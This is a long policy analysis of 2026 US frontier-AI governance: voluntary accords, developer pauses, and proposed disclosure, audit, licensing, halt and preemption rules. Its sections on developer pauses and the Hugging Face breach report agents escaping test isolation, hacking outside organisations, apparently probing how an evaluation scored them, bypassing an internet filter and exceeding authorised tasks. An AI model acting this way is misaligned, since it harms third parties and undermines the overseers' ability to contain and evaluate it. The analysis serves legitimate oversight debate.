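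The day before, groups ranging from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity had asked Trump to publish the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that national security might justify withholding some portions, but argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source laboratories. They also wanted Congress to see it before writing its own rules.

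Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearances, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. It also calls for public criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access to a covered model. Without such criteria, officials could favour companies they like. Tom's Hardware quotes a Cato Institute analyst who fears "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

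### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Executives from Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

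The accord is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The monitoring covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and the controls should keep models from hacking other systems.
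2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also promised to meet and develop common standards, and accepted that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

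None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or to stop training when a control fails. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could pass audits that have little in common. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court will enforce it. According to the Associated Press, his administration had not said by November how it would monitor compliance.

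Even so, the accord is more specific than a general promise to build AI safely. A journalist can ask each company who its auditor is and which directors sit on the committee, and a false answer could draw the FTC's attention. Outsiders would find it much harder to establish whether the auditor saw everything it needed to.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, lists Vice President JD Vance, Pete Hegseth and Treasury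 Secretary Scott Bessent among the members. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

The task force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The deadline is 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement, though the charter allows an extension. At its first meeting, in mid-October, the task force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Sacks co-chairs that council, according to Hindustan Times.

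Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the task force would rely mainly on industry to manage risk. But its charter also has it examine whether the law should require developers to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Applying such a requirement to every developer would probably take a new statute. The report will also discuss the dangers of excessive regulation.

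The task force cannot order a company to do anything, although some of its members have legal powers in their own jobs. El Cronista found nothing in the announcement that gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord. According to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), Clayton said two weeks later that the group had set out "a protocol and path" for making sure companies carry out the accord. He did not say what would happen to a company that did not comply. Representative Lori Trahan, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, told CNN that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress.

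### The developers' own pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026, after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during evaluations. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks and covered training that prepared OpenAI's latest models for deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

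Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. It wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September, in another incident at OpenAI, an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters reported that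 OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

According to public accounts, the companies made all these decisions themselves, and no federal body asked for a pause. The FTC had already begun its inquiry, so officials may have applied pressure in private.

In another case, however, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to a July report by the Congressional Research Service. The report gives no legal basis for the demand, so it is unclear whether the government could have enforced it if Anthropic had refused.

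The pauses are good evidence that developers will sometimes accept a delay without a legal order. They are weaker evidence that self-policing prevents harm, because both companies acted only after their agents had caused trouble. Outsiders also had to rely on the companies to tell them what had stopped and when it was safe to resume. The federal practices of October still leave the decision to resume to the developer's leadership.

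### The case for self-policing, and competition

The administration argues that strict rules could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would make it easier to deal with the dangers. He expects safety mechanisms to develop through dialogue, as they did in finance, where the Federal Reserve and the SEC worked out risk models with industry. Companies also know their own systems best and can change a test in days, whereas a regulation often takes more than a year.

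The comparison with finance is only partly convincing. Bankers have a strong reason to take the Federal Reserve's views seriously because it can restrict a bank that manages its risks badly, whereas CAISI cannot restrict an AI developer. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have promoted independent evaluators, but the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit the evaluators' access or stop working with them.

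Competition may also persuade a company to give up a promise just when keeping it would become a burden. Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rulebook for dangerous models, had committed the company to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. A new version, which no regulator had to approve, dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

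There is a reasonable argument for what Anthropic did. If a careful developer stops alone, less careful rivals may take the lead and the world may be no safer. But the same reasoning is an argument against relying on separate promises, because each company's promise then depends on what its competitors do. Anthropic's pause in August shows that it will still stop some work voluntarily. The pause lasted weeks and covered particular environments and tests, so it gives little evidence of whether the company would halt a whole training run for months while a rival caught up.

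In September, Amodei called for the industry to coordinate the pace of its progress, and Altman agreed that developers needed to "pace the frontier". A company that will slow down only if its competitors do needs a way to check that they are slowing down. The accord does not provide one, because each company's auditors report to its own board.

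## Disclosure, audits, licences and stop orders: the mandatory powers now proposed

Several members of Congress want to impose legal duties on developers, who can withdraw from a voluntary agreement whenever they like. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain. The article cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

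The table ranks six powers by how much of a developer's decision-making they would transfer to officials.

| Power | What officials could do | Who would hold it | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of safety plans | Make a developer publish how it assesses and reduces serious risks | Commerce Department | Whether the plan covers the required subjects |
| Incident reporting | Make a developer report certain failures by a deadline | Commerce or Homeland Security | What happened, and when the developer found out |
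| Independent audit | Make a developer open its records and systems to outsiders | Private auditors, some with a Commerce licence | Whether the auditors are competent and independent |
| Licence | Forbid training or release without prior approval | A new agency or oversight body | How dangerous a model will be before anyone uses it |
| Power to halt | Suspend work that has already begun | Commerce or Homeland Security | Whether the danger is serious and close |
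| Public ownership or control | Make the developer's decisions themselves | The President or a new public body | How to run an AI company |

The ranking of licences and halt powers is debatable. A halt order is more drastic for the company that receives it, but a licence requirement affects every developer above the threshold, including those whose models are harmless.

### The Hugging Face breach

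An incident from July 2026 helps compare these powers. Agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, during an internal OpenAI evaluation of the models' hacking skills. OpenAI had not released the model involved, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to its technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. It told the public the next day. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

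### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in early June. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft's requirements included that developers disclose information about their models, obtain a form of outside audit and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The heaviest duties applied to frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

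The sponsors revised the draft for seven weeks and introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft because it displaced too much state law, endorsed the narrower bill, according to Capitol Releases. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was more critical of it. The sponsors had also dropped the whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that employees could report an incident to the government confidentially, but the bill would not protect them from losing their jobs for it.

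The bill divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Report critical safety incidents; publish a report when deploying a new model |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; have an annual compliance audit; summarise risks from internal use every three months |
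| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Have a licensed assessor judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

A company enters a higher tier only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on a model but sold nothing would not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor.

Compute thresholds become outdated as training methods improve. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) instead covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices, if the operator also earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. But a cost threshold also becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the rent falls to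 $1, the same money buys about 1.4 × 10^26, and a model trained with 10^26 operations is no longer covered. A test of what a model can do would avoid this problem, but officials could apply it only after the developer had trained the model.

Trahan reworked the bill in November. Broadband Breakfast reports that the version described in her section-by-section summary of 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, and that no bill text had followed by 26 November. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that the new version would also broaden the duty to report incidents. Developers would face further disclosure and audit duties over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors with "little human involvement".

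The July text covers internal use of a model only where that use creates a catastrophic risk. A model that merely helps engineers build a more capable successor might not create one, so the new requirements would fill a gap. They will be hard to write because lawmakers have to decide what counts as "little human involvement", such as whether it includes a case where AI agents design an experiment, run it and write the code, and an engineer approves the result after a quick look.

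Representative Ro Khanna, another Democrat, plans a bill that would go further by prohibiting models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place, according to Crowell & Moring.

### Publishing safety plans

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how they protect its weights, and how they decide whether to deploy it or use it internally. They would have 30 days to publish a justification for any significant change to their frameworks. Had the Act been in force, Anthropic would have had to publish one when it dropped its pledge to pause.

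Publication has the widest support of the six powers because it costs little and leaves decisions to the company. The main objection is that a company could comply fully with a weak plan. The bill partly addresses this by letting the Under Secretary set minimum requirements, but each developer would still choose its own risk thresholds.

A published plan would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI had already published a safety framework. The bill's separate report on each new model would have come too late, because it is due only when the developer deploys the model. After the breach, the plan would at least have let outsiders compare what OpenAI did with what it had said it would do.

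Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposal would impose a broader duty. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* says developers would owe a duty of care to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users. Even this duty might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's agents when they attacked it.

### Reporting incidents

The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary. The June draft allowed 15 days. Four kinds of event count:

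- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

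The Hugging Face breach would probably count as a loss of control, because supposedly isolated agents attacked an outside company. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and OpenAI could argue that it was able to shut the agents down at any time. Deception would be harder to show, because that test requires evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI itself.

Even if the duty applied, it would have changed little. The 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If that was on 20 July, OpenAI's report would have been due on 23 July, two days after it told the public. Hugging Face would have had no duty to report anything, but it could have used the bill's confidential reporting channel, which anyone can use. Commerce officials could then have asked the few developers with sufficiently capable agents to check their logs, perhaps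 several days before OpenAI found the cause.

The best argument against incident reporting is that it can punish careful companies. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents and have to report them, while a careless one can truthfully say it knew of none. Audits would reduce this problem because an outsider could check how well the company monitors its models.

Incident reporting has supporters in both parties. In a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited the escape from OpenAI's test environment and said such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors". Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework would require developers to report loss of control over agents and unsafe recursive self-improvement, according to Crowell & Moring. However, reports under the FRONTIER Act would mostly stay confidential, and Congress would get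 anonymised totals once a year, starting by January 2028.

Lieu introduced his bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but the bill probably would not cover it. The bill gives operators 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security, but it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It also covers only systems that an operator offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the system involved.

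Two other bills described by Crowell & Moring, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would make it possible to sue the developers and operators of agents that hack other organisations. Victims could then seek compensation, which these reports would not provide.

### Independent audits

The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside review: an annual audit of whether a large developer complied with its own framework, and an assessment of whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. Private firms, known as independent verification organisations, would carry out these assessments under a Commerce Department licence and report at least every six months. They could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, including those used only internally. The White House accord also includes a promise of outside evaluation, but the bill would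 make access a legal duty and require the results to be sent to the government.

Under the bill, assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The bill does not set a maximum acceptable risk. Suppose a model would bring $500 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model could pass. Many people would not accept a 1% chance of a disaster that large, especially if the benefits went mostly to the developer and its customers.

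The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) appears to be a commentary on OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal framework. It says that the necessary evaluation methods do not yet exist, nor do measures of recursive self-improvement and loss of control or a pool of certified assessors. It predicts that developing all of these will take several years. If so, an early audit might only confirm that a developer has the right documents.

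Even with private assessors, the government would still need its own expertise. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that "every element" of the applicant's plan was adequate. The June draft, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, gave this job to CAISI, which has experience testing models. The July bill gives it to the Under Secretary, a new official who would have to build a staff while writing three sets of rules in 180 days. Expert panels could help, though many of the people qualified to sit on them have worked for the developers.

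The assessors could also become too friendly with the companies they assess. The bill requires them to be independent of the industry. They would lose their licences if a model they had approved proved inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had ignored their advice. But they would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct. This immunity might persuade more firms to enter a risky new market, but it also removes one of the main reasons for assessors to be careful.

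OpenAI itself called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, according to Reuters. The Institute for Security and Technology discusses requirements that include evaluations for severe risks, outside audits, comparable transparency reports and a "procurement gate", which presumably means models would have to meet certain conditions before agencies could buy them.

The FRONTIER Act's audits are unlikely to burden smaller companies much, although critics often suspect that this is the aim when a market leader asks for regulation. If the bill's reviews cost a company $10 million a year, the smallest firm in the large tier would pay about 3% of its AI spending, and a start-up that trained smaller models would pay nothing. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office similarly says that the bill concentrates on the largest developers. Incumbents could still benefit if they helped write the assessment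 methods and competitors then had to meet standards designed around the incumbents' own systems.

Before the Hugging Face breach, an assessor could have checked whether the test environment was isolated, but might well have missed the weakness, since OpenAI's own engineers did. An assessor that visits every six months would also have been unlikely to notice a three-day attack while it was happening. Audits would have been most useful after the breach, because the Under Secretary could have ordered a special assessment without OpenAI's consent, whereas METR needed the company's cooperation for its investigation.

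A very large developer would have a year to hire an assessor after Commerce licensed the first one. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and officials took the full 180 days allowed to write the licensing rules, a developer could wait until at least mid-2028 to hire one.

### Licences before training or release

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register before they train or operate a frontier model, by filing a current statement of their owners and contacts and paying a fee. This is a little like licensing, but the Under Secretary, unlike a licensing official, could not reject a complete statement on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

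In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that an independent oversight body license the most sophisticated general-purpose models. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would forbid developers to release an advanced system unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. It is milder than the 2023 proposal in one respect, because developers would not have to pass the tests.

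The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar is much stricter. It would pause systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process was working, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would then write safety rules and review models, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. A cluster of 100,000 chips that needs twelve days to reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold would reach 10^25 operations in a little over a day. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. A group called Irreplaceable wants to go further and is running a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development while Congress writes a law, Associated Press reports.

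The case for licences is that some mistakes are irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, so a review after release comes too late. The main difficulty is that officials deciding before training would know the planned compute, data and security arrangements, but would have to predict the finished model's abilities. They would also be blamed if they approved a model that caused a disaster, while few people would notice the benefits lost if they refused a safe one. This would encourage them to refuse too often or demand too much testing.

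Incumbents would also gain more from licences than from audits. A start-up waiting six months for approval has to keep paying its engineers and renting its chips, while an established rival can earn money from its existing models. OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models, and critics suspected him of seeking this advantage. A firm deadline for decisions and an independent appeal would reduce the advantage, though the deadline would also give officials less time to examine a model they didn't understand.

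A licence for release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the agents escaped during a test of an unreleased model. A licence for training might have prevented it if the conditions had covered the security of later tests and someone had checked compliance. The Sanders-Casar pause would almost certainly have prevented it if it had been in force before OpenAI trained the model, but it would also have stopped much work that harmed nobody.

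### The power to halt

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a developer's training, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, which could take effect without warning if the danger was too close to hold a hearing first. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings. Orders would also cover modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained largely on its outputs. A company that disobeyed could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

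Lieu's bill would require operators to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, and would let Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a covered incident. Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it with Republican Nathaniel Moran and wants Congress to pass it before January.

Neither bill would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way. OpenAI did not identify its agents until a week after the attack had ended, so officials would not have known whom to order to stop. A shutdown switch would not have helped either, because someone has to notice a problem before using it. From 20 July, the Secretary could have used the FRONTIER Act to restrict the model until OpenAI had secured its test environment, but only with evidence that further use created a material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. A three-day breach at one company might not have been enough.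 *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the bill more broadly for giving officials a lot of information but letting them act only on large events.

The most serious objection to a halt power is that officials could abuse it. A Secretary could suspend a company's best model because the company had criticised the President or because a competitor had better connections. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this concern realistic, since a federal judge found that officials had punished the company for its speech.

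The FRONTIER Act contains several safeguards against this. The Secretary would have to explain each order to Congress within three days and could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The Secretary would also have to prove at an administrative hearing that adequate evidence supported the order. The bill would bar every other federal official, including the President, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could not rely on aggressive readings of the Defense Production Act in such an emergency.

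A company might still lose 45 days to a baseless provisional order, because courts could not review it until a final order had been issued, except on constitutional grounds. Officials could also get around the ban on other restrictions by giving a different reason. For example, the bill would not have prevented the Pentagon from excluding Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Congress could reduce both problems by letting a judge review provisional orders within a few days, as judges already do with temporary restraining orders.

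### Public ownership or control

Ownership and control are different powers. In 2025 the federal government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel but agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters, which left it with little control. In 2008 a federal regulator took over the management of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, while private shareholders kept their shares. Control matters more for AI safety, because whoever has it decides what to train and when to stop.

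Public control was not among the leading proposals the Associated Press listed in December. The 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closest to proposing it, as it would have the Energy Department develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. Supporters can point to nuclear weapons, which Congress placed under civilian government control in 1946 because it considered them too dangerous for private companies. If a model could cause comparable harm, it would be odd to let a chief executive decide whether to train it.

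The best argument against public control is that one administration would both control the most powerful AI systems and supervise them. No outside regulator could stop the government from using a model to monitor its critics. The government would also have to pay the owners fair compensation under the Fifth Amendment, and many researchers might leave.

Government ownership might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. Officials would have learned of it as soon as the developer's own staff did, but those staff took a week to work out what had happened. Government agencies have also lost control of dangerous software. In 2017 criminals and foreign states attacked hospitals and companies around the world with leaked hacking tools widely attributed to the NSA.

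## Whether federal law should displace state AI laws

Congress has not enacted any of these proposals, so the legal duties written specifically for frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. In May 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which adds an annual independent audit, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Congress could override all three, so it can change developers' duties by removing state rules as well as by writing federal ones.

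### Preemption, ceilings and floors

Under the Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law. Lawyers call this preemption, and it happens in three ways:

- Express preemption: Congress writes in a statute that states may not regulate a subject.
- Conflict preemption: a company cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. If a federal law required developers to keep incident reports secret and a state law required them to publish the same reports, the state law would lose.
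- Field preemption: Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it has left no room for the states, even for rules that agree with its own. Courts treat the radiation safety of nuclear power plants this way.

Congress can also choose how much state law to displace. A federal ceiling bars states from demanding more than federal law does, while a floor bars only weaker state rules. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, a state deadline of 24 hours would be invalid under a ceiling but valid under a floor. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so California can require employers to pay more.

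### What the President can do without Congress

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had led the push for the moratorium (Lennett 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). Trump kept trying to displace state laws after the vote. He declared that November that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*), and on 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365.

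The order binds federal officials, but it could not override state AI laws because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gives the President that power. The White House therefore used indirect methods.

The first was litigation. The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. It suggested arguing that some of these laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farmers who bore the cost were in other states.

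The order also told the Commerce Department to deny some broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Other agencies had to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws while they received the money. The qualification about federal law matters because Congress controls spending. The Supreme Court requires conditions on grants to states to be clear and related to the grant's purpose, and the 2021 broadband statute contains no condition about AI laws. The order tried to connect AI laws to broadband funding by having the department explain how a patchwork of AI rules threatens broadband networks.

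Finally, Trump asked agencies to act under their existing statutes. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the FTC was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state law.

Officials can also lobby a state legislature. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill from Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Opposing the White House on this issue did not prevent Fiefia from winning a June primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote.

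### Colorado and the FTC's theory

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring and lending. Trump's order criticised it by name, and both xAI and the Justice Department sued. No court ruled on the suits, because the state rewrote the law first. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. The suits may have hastened the change, but they were not the only reason for it, since Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law and legislators had already postponed it once.

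The FTC continued the campaign on 1 July, when its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. They reasoned that people expect accurate answers from an AI system, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers the answers towards some other goal, and a state law that requires such steering conflicts with the federal ban on deception. The FTC (2026) announced that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the statement also targets the revised Colorado act.

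The theory has a serious weakness because a company could comply with both state law and the FTC Act through disclosure. According to Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026), a company can avoid deception by clearly and repeatedly disclosing that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what users expect. A company in Colorado could therefore adjust its model as the state required and tell users that it had done so. EPIC (2026) also argues that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the FTC framed the document as guidance, not a rule. A judge would therefore have to find the conflict in the FTC Act itself.

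Even if the theory succeeded, it would hardly affect the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, because a duty to publish a safety plan or hire an auditor does not require a model to give inaccurate answers.

### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

Only Congress can clearly displace the state frontier laws. In a framework released on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Lennett reports that states would keep their general laws protecting children and consumers, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. The framework also opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules. Under this plan, developers could have lost their state duties without taking on comparable federal ones.

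The June discussion draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan contained such duties, along with a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. The sponsors narrowed the freeze in their July bill, the FRONTIER Act. Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. Colorado's original law would probably have survived this clause because it addressed discrimination, which is not one of the three areas.

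Within those areas, the clause bars states from setting stricter rules than federal law, and the July text gives it no end date. It would also stop a state from licensing frontier training on safety grounds, because the section on audits covers any approval that a developer needs before training or release. The listed areas do not include state laws that let officials halt a dangerous training run, so a judge would have to decide whether such a law conflicted with the Commerce Secretary's own power to issue emergency orders.

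The word "new" is another problem. It could mean duties that a state creates after Congress passes the bill, in which case California's existing law would stand. But the clause also forbids states to "enforce" such duties, and a July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. Judges interpret the text of a statute and may give a sponsor's summary little weight, so this ambiguity could lead to years of litigation.

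The clause could also leave some companies with no duty. The text before the U.S. House defines an "artificial intelligence developer" as almost anyone who builds or owns a model, but the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations. The definition of catastrophic risk closes much of this gap because it covers only frontier models. The incident-reporting clause, however, covers safety incidents involving any "AI model". A state apparently could not require a small developer to report a serious safety failure, even though federal law would not require it.

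### The Illinois audit under each version

If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 March 2027 in the form in which it was introduced, Illinois would immediately lose the power to enforce its annual audit requirement, because nothing in section 9 delays preemption. Large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to hire an auditor under the federal act, so they could go a year without any legal duty to have an audit. One supporter of the bill, quoted by Capitol Releases, asked Congress to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. The sponsors could easily add this provision without giving up much.

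Illinois would keep some influence. Its attorney general could opt in to enforce the federal audit requirement in court and could still use the state's general fraud law against a company that lied about its audit results.

Trahan's revision of 19 November would replace the ceiling with what she calls "floor preemption". The federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She has not released the bill text, so the right-hand column of this table is inferred from her summary.

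| What Illinois might require | Section 9(b) as introduced | Floor proposed in November |
|---|---|---|
| The same annual audit as federal law | Invalid | Unclear, because it is neither stronger nor weaker |
| An annual audit that also judges whether each large developer's safety plan is good enough | Invalid | Valid, at least for developers with no such federal duty |
| An audit every two years | Invalid | Invalid |
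| An audit for any company that sells AI to Illinois agencies | Valid | Probably valid |

A state law can also be stricter in one respect and weaker in another. Illinois might require auditors to be more independent but let them see fewer internal records. Someone would then have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or provision by provision.

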